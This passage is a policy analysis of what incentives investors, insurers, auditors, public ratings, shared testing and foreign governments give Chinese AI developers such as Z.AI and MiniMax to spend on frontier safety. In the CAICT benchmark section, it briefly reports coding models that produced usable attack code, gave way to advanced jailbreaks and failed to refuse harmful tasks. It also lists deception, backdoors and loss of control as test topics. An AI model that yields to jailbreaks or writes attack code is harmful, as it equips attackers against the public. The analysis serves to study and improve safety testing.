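Zhipu's first report of this kind, for 2025, included sections on technology ethics and information security. An ethics section could describe anything from a committee to a large testing programme, so the heading alone is weak evidence of spending. The exchange could make the reports more useful by asking AI developers how many staff work on frontier safety, which models they tested and whether anyone outside the company checked the results.

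Investors would need to care only a little about safety to make it worth paying for. On 7 July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's latest grades, which included a D- for Z.AI. The next day Z.AI offered investors 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). On a US$4 billion sale, a 1 per cent lower price would cost the company US$40 million. The hypothetical test programme would cost less than a tenth of that, including the cost of the delay.

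Z.AI sold its shares at the bottom of the price range, but very large sales usually need a discount, so this doesn't show that investors punished it for the grade. Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that the shares had climbed earlier in the year to more than ten times their January offer price. Poor safety grades didn't prevent that rise.

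Similarly, CrowdStrike's report that hackers were using DeepSeek's model didn't stop DeepSeek's $15 billion funding round, though investors may have decided before they saw the findings.

A proper test of whether investors react to safety would compare a developer's share price with those of similar companies just after a safety incident. Even then, a small reaction would be hard to see in Z.AI's and MiniMax's shares, because price cuts and rivals' launches move them so much.

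Some investors notice a reputation for safety. KGI's broker note *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026) is subtitled "China's Emerging Anthropic?" and lists AI safety among Anthropic's strengths, along with reasoning and coding. An investor looking for a Chinese Anthropic might therefore want the safety work too. But the note gives no separate value for safety, and Anthropic's investors may care far more about its sales.

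Shareholders have less reason to ignore harm to outsiders when they own parts of many companies. Tencent, for example, has stakes in several start-ups and trains its own models. If one start-up caused a disaster and Beijing responded by restricting the whole industry, Tencent would lose money on all of them. It therefore has a stronger financial reason to ask for safety tests than an investor with shares in only one developer.

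Tencent may have little power to insist on them, though, at least at DeepSeek, where it invested without getting a vote. Its best chance to make demands was probably before it invested.

### Insurers and auditors

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how likely a loss is and how much it would have to pay, then adding a margin for its costs and profit. In the first section's example, the test programme cut the chance of an incident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose an insurer covers that incident and adds a quarter to the expected payout. The table shows the premiums in yuan for three levels of liability.

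| Damage the developer is liable for | Premium without tests | Premium with tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| 1 billion | 25 million | 12.5 million | 12.5 million |
| 5 billion | 125 million | 62.5 million | 62.5 million |

Running the tests alone costs a developer 25 million yuan, and the lower premium covers this only if the developer is liable for all the harm. If several developers share the tests, the cost is 6.5 million yuan, and the lower premium also covers it when the developer is liable for 1 billion yuan. Insurance gives developers little reason to spend on safety when the law leaves victims to bear most of the damage.

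Compulsory insurance could still add something to liability, because a manager who considered catastrophe far-fetched would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Insurance also helps because a start-up can't lose more than it owns. A company worth 1 billion yuan has no financial reason to worry about the other 4 billion of a 5-billion-yuan claim, unless it has to buy insurance for the full amount.

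But insurance can make a developer less careful. If the developer pays the same premium whether or not it tests, it saves nothing by testing, and the insurer pays for any accident. The insurer therefore needs a reliable way to tell careful developers from careless ones.

Outside audits could provide it. Brundage and colleagues describe audits in which independent experts with secure access to private information check a developer's safety claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They focus on the most capable models and those no more than a year behind. That would include the best Chinese models, which trail by about four to eight months.

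The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can usually judge only a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

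An auditor with good access could look at training processes, model internals and records of safety decisions, and could interview staff. It could also see how a developer divides its computing power, which would help show how much goes to safety. Outsiders can now only guess at that share. The audit would also cover models used only by the company's own staff, which China's filing rules exempt.

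At 1 billion yuan of liability, a developer that passes the audit pays a premium of 12.5 million yuan instead of 25 million. If shared tests cost it 6.5 million, it saves money as long as the audit costs less than 6 million. But the audit would have to be repeated often, because its conclusions may no longer hold after a model update. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional detailed reviews of things that change slowly (such as governance), extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. For Chinese developers that release models every few weeks, the extra reviews could be a large part of the cost.

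Auditors also need to be independent of the developers they audit, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

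A system like this would face several obstacles in China:

- **Few public commitments to check.** With no published frontier safety policy from Z.AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek, an auditor would have to use an official standard, and the current one is about content.
- **Uncertain liability.** An insurer can't set a sensible premium until it knows roughly when courts would make it pay, and the government's draft liability rule leaves that open.
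- **Little experience with independent testing.** Z.AI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent dangerous-capability tests before releasing its most capable model. OpenAI listed several outside testers, including SecureBio for biological risks and Irregular for cyber risks.
- **Doubts about independence.** CAICT has relevant skills, but it belongs to a ministry that also promotes the industry. A foreign auditor would need access to technology that Beijing is trying to keep from leaving the country.

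The Chinese system also relies heavily on direct contact between developers and officials. In an interview cited by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan describes frontier regulation as depending mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. A private auditor would have to persuade companies to share information they usually give only to the state, if they give it to anyone.

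AI risk is hard for insurers to price, in China and elsewhere, because they usually set prices from records of past losses and AI has caused few large accidents. One insurer could easily estimate a 0.2 per cent chance of an accident where another estimated 2 per cent, and a developer would choose the cheaper policy. Insurers may also prefer to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, so that companies know what their insurance covers.

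### Public ratings

A public rating can put pressure on a developer because journalists, job applicants and purchasing managers who would never read a technical report can understand an F. A good grade can help a company recruit and sell, but only if the people it wants to impress notice it.

Z.AI answered the Future of Life Institute's surveys for the summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of its index, the longest record of responding among the Chinese companies. DeepSeek has answered none, and neither has Alibaba, which joined the index in winter 2025. Z.AI gains a little just by replying, because the institute counts participation as one of its indicators.

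The Future of Life Institute raised Z.AI's grade from an F to a D in its winter 2025 index. It credited the company for letting outside evaluators publish safety results without censorship and for being willing to defer to external authorities in an emergency. This is the best sign that a rating may have influenced a Chinese developer, but the index doesn't show that the first grade caused the change. Z.AI was also preparing to list its shares, which would have given it another reason to look more open.

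Z.AI has been much slower to take steps that would cost more or limit its choices. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked it to publish the policy it had promised in Seoul and to publish more risk tests with its models. A year later Z.AI had no policy, and its risk assessment still got an F. The institute has also asked it twice, without success, to publish a policy protecting employees who report safety problems. In the 2026 survey, Z.AI said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI safe but hadn't published it because the field was changing fast and much remained uncertain.

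The record outside China is mixed too. Meta didn't answer the winter 2025 survey, but it answered the next one after the institute recommended it. xAI, which had always replied before, stopped replying. Anthropic's overall score fell by only a hundredth of a point between the two latest editions, although it had dropped its promise to pause development. According to Axios, the reviewers complained that the leading companies were "moving the goalposts", but a company that looked only at Anthropic's score might conclude that abandoning a promise has little effect on its rating.

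Foreign ratings also don't easily reach the people who matter most to a Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute's website lists some of the media that covered earlier editions of its ratings, including The New York Times, Reuters and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, but no major mainland newspaper. A Chinese manager may worry more about a domestic regulator's opinion than about an American non-profit's grade. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so it should be more sensitive to foreign opinion, but the institute doesn't grade it.

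Developers can also dismiss the grades as foreign. The institute admitted in 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric" and gave heavy weight to self-regulation and information sharing, which are less common in Chinese companies. The grades are harder to dismiss now that the institute gives reviewers background on Chinese regulation and the panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

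Official Chinese ratings should have more influence in China, but anonymity has weakened them, because customers can't avoid a risky model without knowing which one it is. CAICT didn't reveal which of the three companies it tested in 2025 had made the two high-risk models. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese model had produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it.

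Suppose a high-risk rating would cost a named developer 30 million yuan in lost profit, and 25 million yuan of safety work would prevent the rating. The developer would have a financial reason to do the work. Now suppose the rating is anonymous, and customers become equally suspicious of the developer and its two rivals, so that each loses 10 million yuan. The developer would have to spend 25 million to save itself 10 million, so it would no longer have a financial reason to do the work. Its rivals would lose 20 million between them, even if their models were safer.

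American government testers name the models they assess, which can help a developer as well as embarrass it. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2's. Z.AI could use that finding to attract customers who would never read about the model's lack of refusals. A rating meant to improve safety should therefore give safety its own prominent score.

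CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise results from its 2026 tests. Naming the models would make the results much more useful to buyers, particularly if public bodies asked for a certificate before they signed a contract. But registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT could discourage this by publishing a list of all the leading developers, showing which declined to take part.

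## Can shared testing and public research make safety cheaper?

Shared testing could make frontier safety much cheaper, because a public body can write a test once for every developer to use. China already has several bodies that write such tests, and its safety research is growing fast. But even a cheap test costs something, and developers with no reason to run it will probably skip it. Lower costs are therefore likely to make much difference only where rules, customers or the threat of liability already give developers some reason to test.

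### What sharing saves

Suppose biologists charge 3 million yuan to write and check a set of test tasks, and running the set on one model costs 200,000. If nine developers each commission their own set, they spend 28.8 million yuan in total. If they share one set, they spend 4.8 million, or a little over 500,000 each.

Shortening the delay caused by testing matters at least as much as lowering fees. In the first section's invented example, sharing cut a developer's cost from 25 million yuan to 6.5 million, and more than half of the saving came from cutting the delay from 10 days to three. A free test that still took 10 days would cost the developer 15 million yuan. The developer would decline it, because the test would be worth only 10 million yuan to it even with the larger share of liability in that example. A public testing body therefore needs enough staff and chips to return results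 quickly.

CAICT doesn't yet test models quickly enough to fit every launch schedule. It invited companies to register for its first tests of 2026 and planned to run them in June and July, according to ChinAI. A developer that finished a model in August would have had to wait for another round or launch without a test result.

### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with the AI Industry Alliance of China, which gets companies to take part. CAICT's leading role in the alliance probably gives it considerable influence over the industry, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS.

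The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. Version 2.0, which CAICT released on 10 February 2026, added three areas, AI Safety in China reports:

- frontier safety, which includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport;
- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

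CAICT tests for only some of the risks on its list. Its first tests in 2024 included topics such as power-seeking by models, but its published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations (invented facts) and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new list. Early results that year showed that agents running on users' own devices rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse harmful tasks. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the remaining frontier risks.

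The 2025 test of 15 coding models is the best evidence that CAICT can find dangerous capabilities. CAICT asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced jailbreaks and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

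CAICT rated two of the models high risk and only four below medium risk. A developer could use such detailed results to decide which refusals to strengthen. But the 58-page report CAICT published with the results did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, though CAICT's president had previously stressed those risks.

CAICT probably keeps most results anonymous because companies register voluntarily and a bad public result might scare them off. This reason is weaker for the coding models, because all 15 were open-source and CAICT could have downloaded them without permission.

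Anonymity weakens cost-sharing less than it weakens public ratings, because a developer still saves money if CAICT tells it privately how its own model performed. But its rivals can't find out whose model did best and copy the methods that made it safer.

### Duplicated and neglected tests

Developers save less when each agency builds its own benchmark. In July 2026 a second centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build one, as Richard Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in categories such as content safety, fairness and privacy. The content standard that developers use for their filings also has 31 risks, so the new benchmark may mostly help with work they already have to do.

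Zhou Bowen, who heads both the Shanghai AI Laboratory and TC260's AI safety group, has suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. If Chinese agencies also accepted each other's results, a developer could satisfy several of them with one test.

Somebody also has to keep a shared test up to date, because developers may train on published questions and newer models can do things the old questions don't measure. In mid-2025 ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT's was still getting regular updates. The makers of SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024, although they updated their other benchmarks about once a week. Flames, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. Developers may have kept using both tests privately, so this is better evidence that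 the makers neglected them than that developers did.

### A biological example of yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have also given developers a free template. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks, and the laboratory has published results from its own risk tests.

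Suppose a developer uses the framework's yellow line (a warning) and red line (an unacceptable risk) to judge whether its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The following thresholds are invented.

The model might cross the yellow line when it answers questions about laboratory problems as well as a specialist. The developer would then have a reason to tighten its safeguards and pay for a closer test. The result would not prove that a beginner could succeed, since laboratory work also takes practical skill.

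The closer test could be a supervised trial with harmless materials, in which one group of beginners would use the model and another would use only a search engine. If the first group could complete critical steps that the second could not, the model would cross the red line. The developer would then hold back the release until it had reduced the risk. For an open-weight model, this might mean never publishing the weights.

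A trial costs far more than a shared set of questions. Any developer can run the questions within hours, but a trial needs volunteers, supervisors and a laboratory for weeks. Only developers whose models crossed the yellow line would need a trial, and one public laboratory could probably run all the trials.

### The association that does not test

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does not seem a natural host for such a laboratory. It mainly represents China in international discussions of AI, and it also advises the government. Its British and American counterparts test models, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found no sign that CnAISDA was set up to do so itself.

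CnAISDA would struggle to make safety cheaper through shared testing and public research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that it began as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua University, CAICT and other institutions, with no budget or staff of its own. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

Several CnAISDA members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, test models. Some of their tests check whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. They also note that a network spares the government from choosing one institution over the others. But a developer has no single place to go for a full set of tests. CnAISDA could reduce this problem by getting its members to agree on a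 common set, without testing models itself.

### Do research papers reach products?

Chinese researchers published a couple of papers a month on frontier safety in 2023, rising fairly steadily to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database, cited by The Cognitive Revolution. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of nearly 15 a month in the half-year before May 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia AI's later counts as about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

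Most of this work seems to come from universities and public institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one paper in ten. It is unclear how many papers come from the nine developers, or how many have led any of them to change a model. Even a high count from developers would be hard to interpret, because a company can publish a good paper on deception without applying it to the model it sells.

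Research seems most likely to reach a product when it fixes something that annoys customers or wastes computing power. For example, researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly. DeepSeek pays for that computing power, so it has a good commercial reason to fix the fault. Similarly, when OpenClaw spread in early 2026, researchers from CAICT and two universities published a security flaw and a patch for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced a tool for checking the agent's security.

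Progress is harder in research on extreme misuse. At an event around the World AI Conference in July, researchers presented a way to isolate dangerous capabilities in models built from many specialised parts, known as experts. A developer could supposedly switch off or remove the harmful experts. If this worked, it would also protect downloaded copies. But the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution could find no published paper on the method.

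Public research also trains people whom developers can hire. Graduates who have spent years on safety need less training and may bring tests that a company would otherwise have to invent. A new safety centre at Tsinghua hopes to help by sending students abroad and hosting foreign researchers. ChinaTalk's author, who has lived in Beijing, met many talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found few paid jobs.

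ByteDance has created some of the missing jobs. Its research unit, Seed, set up an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting 10 researchers for it, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its most capable models. If it keeps that promise, the computing power could cost much more than the salaries.

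### Where public money could go

ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent safety work in China has almost no money. Chinese charities must work under the Communist Party's leadership, and the law limits foreign funding. Public money is therefore the more realistic source in China, and it has three obvious uses.

**Computing time for tests.** Chinese cities already subsidise computing power. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that Shenzhen gave about 40 companies nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers in March 2025. Hangzhou allocates 250 million yuan a year. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone repays 30 per cent of a company's computing costs, up to 20 million yuan.

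It is unclear whether any of these schemes requires safety work in return. A city could easily add such a condition, for example by reserving 5 per cent of its vouchers for dangerous-capability tests. In Hangzhou that would be 12.5 million yuan a year, enough for more than 35 runs of the hypothetical $50,000 test in the section on computing power.

A discount on computing time would do much less by itself. Yizhuang's 30 per cent discount would save a developer about 100,000 yuan on one of those runs. In the invented example, where a day's delay costs 1.5 million yuan, a delay of less than two hours would wipe out that saving. A voucher available only after a developer had tested its model would be a stronger incentive, because a developer that skipped testing would risk losing the whole subsidy.

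Some local government money already goes directly to safety. Shanghai and Beijing both set up AI safety and governance laboratories in 2024, though according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*, there was no news of any activity at the Shanghai laboratory by the end of that year. Grants would do more to lower developers' costs if they required researchers to publish working tools along with their papers.

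According to AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, propose a permanent national centre to assess the risks of open-source AI. Companies, safety experts and regulators would use it to agree on common testing methods and sort models by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. Liao and Zhang don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. An expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, goes further and calls for countries to share evaluation tools and testing platforms.

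### Would developers use what they were given?

The template from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is an early test of whether developers will use free help. It had been available for about a year when the Future of Life Institute graded Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in July 2026, but none of the three had published a frontier safety policy, so the work of writing one was probably not what stopped them.

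Because the content compliance filing is compulsory, private vendors now offer to handle it for companies, as ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes. If regulators added dangerous-capability tests to the filing, vendors would have a reason to sell those too, perhaps without any subsidy. Public money would still be useful for biology, where careful trials are expensive and few vendors are likely to have the right laboratory.

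A free public test could also make safety worse if developers used it to replace better tests of their own. Suppose a developer's private tests catch 80 of every 100 dangerous faults, and a public test catches 50. If the developer drops its own tests, it misses 50 faults instead of 20, though it may gain an official certificate to show customers. The host of The Cognitive Revolution suspects that Chinese companies and officials both see setting safety standards as the government's job, which would make developers more likely to drop their own tests.

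Most Chinese developers currently show little sign of testing for dangerous capabilities, so a public test would have little to replace. The risk of public tests replacing developers' own would grow as developers built up safety teams. A public body could reduce this risk by asking to see a developer's own results before running its test, and by concentrating on expensive work that no single company would pay for.

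Some tests will always depend on the developer. CAICT can download an open-weight model after its release, but it can't test an unfinished or purely internal one unless the company hands it over. ByteDance's plan calls for its own team to audit models throughout development and for universities and other institutions to check the results independently.

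## Can foreign governments change the calculation from outside?

Foreign governments have the most influence over Chinese developers that want to sell in their markets. They can require safety tests as a condition of sale. The European Union has a law that requires such tests for the most capable models, and it has begun to question Chinese companies under that law. But no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The US government could also offer chips in return for safety work, though in November 2026 it was making chips harder to get.

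### Two plans for the American market

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials suggested several ways to restrict Chinese models, from banning them in government systems to using emergency powers over commercial transactions. Many American companies use these models, and 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting them. That summer the legal website Just Security published two essays that rejected an outright ban but disagreed about what to do instead.

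Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese models pass the same tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. Testing would continue after launch, and the authorities could withdraw a model if they found a new flaw. The testers might work for an industry body under government supervision, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, or for a network of auditors vetted by CAISI. The plan would require testing of which there is now little public evidence. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests for all three risks with a frontier text model.

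Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* concentrates on Chinese models. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, sets out three steps:

1. **Test.** CAISI would test Chinese models regularly and publish the results. The author thinks $60 million a year would give it enough capacity. CAISI once tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but indecisive leaders at the Commerce Department held up the results for months.
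2. **Standardise.** The federal standards agency that houses CAISI would write testing standards. It can't make them binding, but cloud companies and large buyers could adopt them first, and federal procurement could follow. The agency's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts in this way.
3. **Restrict.** The Commerce Department could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to the developers' own services. It has used the same powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and against Chinese and Russian technology for connected cars.

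The restriction plan would give developers less reason to spend on frontier safety. Its examples of what to measure include jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, but not help with biological weapons. China's content rules require public chatbots to give approved answers on political subjects, so a developer might fail the ideological test however much it spent on preventing catastrophe, unless it built a separate model for export.

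The same author wants Washington to "degrade" China's AI developers through tighter chip controls. A developer that expects to be shut out no matter what it does has no reason to pay for safety tests.

### What can a market rule reach?

A government has more control over some ways of using a model than others.

| How a customer uses the model | Whom the government can regulate | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
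| Through a domestic cloud company | The cloud company | Strong |
| Through a government contract | The agency that buys it | Strong |
| Through the Chinese developer's own service | The developer, and companies that connect to it | Moderate |
| As a downloaded copy | Each user | Weak |

Cloud companies are probably the best target, because a few of them serve many customers and they have a lot to lose by breaking the law. They currently ask for little. According to the restriction plan, Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now leaves customers to evaluate the safety of models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, according to its documentation.

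Moonshot also has a financial interest in foreign hosts. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If a government barred hosts from offering untested models, Moonshot could lose any income from those agreements.

A test could come too late to stop people from downloading a model. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launch, and American users could download them from then on. A government could discourage early publication by refusing hosting permission to any model whose developer published the weights before the model passed the tests. Developers who published early would then lose sales, though somebody determined to misuse the model could still get a copy. Neither essay spells out such a rule.

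### What are foreign sales worth?

MiniMax has the most to lose among the developers whose figures appear in earlier sections. It earned about 61 per cent of its first-half revenue, or roughly $71 million, outside mainland China. If its margin was the same everywhere, those sales left it about $13 million, or 85 million yuan, after the direct costs of serving customers.

The test programme in the first section cost 25 million yuan, including delay. If every foreign market required it, MiniMax could test three models in half a year and still earn more from those markets than the tests cost. But a country with a fifth of the foreign sales would be worth only about 17 million yuan, which is less than the cost of one programme but enough for two sets of shared tests at 6.5 million yuan each.

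These figures probably understate what MiniMax would pay to stay in a large market, because a start-up expects its sales to grow. They would overstate the pressure on a company that sells mostly in China. DeepSeek could also give up some foreign sales for several years, because its investors are willing to wait.

Governments would have more influence if they accepted the same tests. The United States, Britain and eight other governments already share evaluation methods through an international network. Under the restriction plan, close partners would run standing joint assessments, which could spare developers from repeating similar tests in each country.

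A market rule could lead a developer to leave a small market rather than pay for tests. Local companies would then lose some cheap models, and the remaining suppliers could raise their prices.

### European law

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including Chinese companies. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a company's duties depend on whether its model poses "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm and misuse in areas such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The table is based on Arab48's account.

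| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents, and information for companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt under certain conditions | Yes |
| Copyright policy and a summary of the training material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations, attack tests and measures to reduce risk | No | No | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports and protection of the model against cyber attacks | No | No | Yes |

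The open-source exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid testing such a model by releasing the weights, though it can under China's filing rules.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The largest Chinese models had used about twice that by October 2026. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the European rule covers Chinese models that California's law does not.

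On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties with fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she didn't name, received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

It is also unclear what the Commission asked them. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Virkkunen, about 10 developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 companies got questions about copyright and training data. The Chinese companies may have received only the copyright questions, from which we would learn nothing about frontier safety.

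The safety questions covered independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after launch, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These questions would have been awkward for Z.AI if it received them, because it had told the Future of Life Institute that it commissioned no independent dangerous-capability tests before releasing its most capable model. A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate.

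The EU's research centre and its cybersecurity agency have been testing Chinese open-weight models, according to a Politico report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. The research centre runs the models on its own secure computers and hasn't negotiated special access with the developers. Its tests are for scientific comparison, not enforcement, but the same skills would help with an official evaluation.

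A developer can show that it complies with the law by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but companies that don't sign must still obey the law. Arab48 mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. None of these is Chinese, but the list is incomplete, so a Chinese developer may have signed too.

The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for a developer of MiniMax's size in early 2026 would be €15 million, or very roughly 120 million yuan. Spending 25 million yuan on tests would be worthwhile if skipping them raised the chance of that fine by about 21 percentage points. With shared tests, about 5 points would be enough. Alibaba could face a far larger fine because 3 per cent of its turnover is much more than €15 million.

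The threat is weaker if a developer has no staff or property in Europe, because the Commission may struggle to collect a fine. European customers may also oppose strict enforcement. In October a leading German technology company said it was dropping Mistral in favour of Chinese open-source models, according to the Politico report.

In May, Chen predicted that several Chinese companies would hurry to meet the European requirements before August. Z.AI's public record doesn't support her prediction so far, since the company still had no published frontier safety policy in July. But companies can send documents to the Commission privately, so outsiders might not see an effort to comply.

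### Could Washington trade chips for safety?

Chips may be the most valuable thing Washington could offer. It could, for example, license the export of a set number of advanced chips to a developer that published dangerous-capability tests and let outsiders check them. Unlike a general relaxation of export controls, this would give the developer a reason to run the tests as well as more computing power to run them.

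American policy was moving the other way in late 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

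A Chinese developer can't avoid the limit by using a foreign subsidiary, because the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both this rule and American rivals' efforts to stop them using tactics they had long relied on.

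The rule would probably hinder training more than basic safety tests. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the hypothetical $50,000 test in the section on computing power would use 20,000 chip-hours. A developer that rented 750 chips could finish it in a little over a day. Large-scale retraining and monitoring would be harder to do within the limit.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Washington could in principle exempt safety testing too. But inspectors would have to verify that the developer didn't also use the chips to train its next model, which could be difficult at a data centre in a third country.

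Such a trade has little political support. The Commerce Department's notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), justifies the rule on national security grounds and doesn't mention developers' safety practices. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, said the best American chips were "simply not for sale" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He objects to China having the chips at all, so a better safety record wouldn't address his objection.

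China may also want the chips less than it did. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says they have ordered few H200s because China is building up its own chip industry. So an offer of older chips may not persuade a developer to open its records to foreign inspectors.

### Z.AI and the Entity List

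Z.AI is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the US government believes are acting against its national security or foreign policy interests. This probably makes it harder for the company to join international safety work. American researchers can usually share published tests freely, but they may need a licence to give Z.AI unpublished software or technical data. The most useful tests for dangerous capabilities are often unpublished, because developers could train on the questions and attackers could learn from them. A cautious American university or safety group might avoid Z.AI altogether.

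The listing may be one reason Z.AI had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities, but the company hasn't said so. It could still have hired testers in China or in a country that doesn't apply the American list.

Washington could remove Z.AI from the list in return for outside audits and a published safety policy. As with chips, this would work only if Washington's concern was safety. The restriction plan compares Z.AI's listing to a possible designation of Moonshot for ties to Chinese security services, and a biology test can't show that a company has no such ties. Other developers may also have noticed that Z.AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and was still added to the list in January 2025.

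A narrower change would be a general licence for safety work with companies on the US Entity List. It could cover test tools, incident reports and advice on safeguards, while the chip ban stayed in place. Z.AI would get no commercial reward, but it could obtain the tests more easily.

### Do chip controls buy time?

Some supporters see the controls themselves as a safety measure. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyber attacks. If controls increase a Chinese open-weight model's lag behind its American equivalent from four months to eight, defenders have four more months to fix the flaws it could find. The racing model in an earlier section also implies that a longer lead allows the leader to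 be more cautious.

This argument depends on people using the extra time well. American developers could spend it making their models more capable, and software maintainers could leave the flaws unfixed. Even if the policy succeeds, it protects the public by delaying Chinese models, not by getting Chinese developers to test them. It may lead those developers to test less, if they use scarce chips for training and paying customers first.

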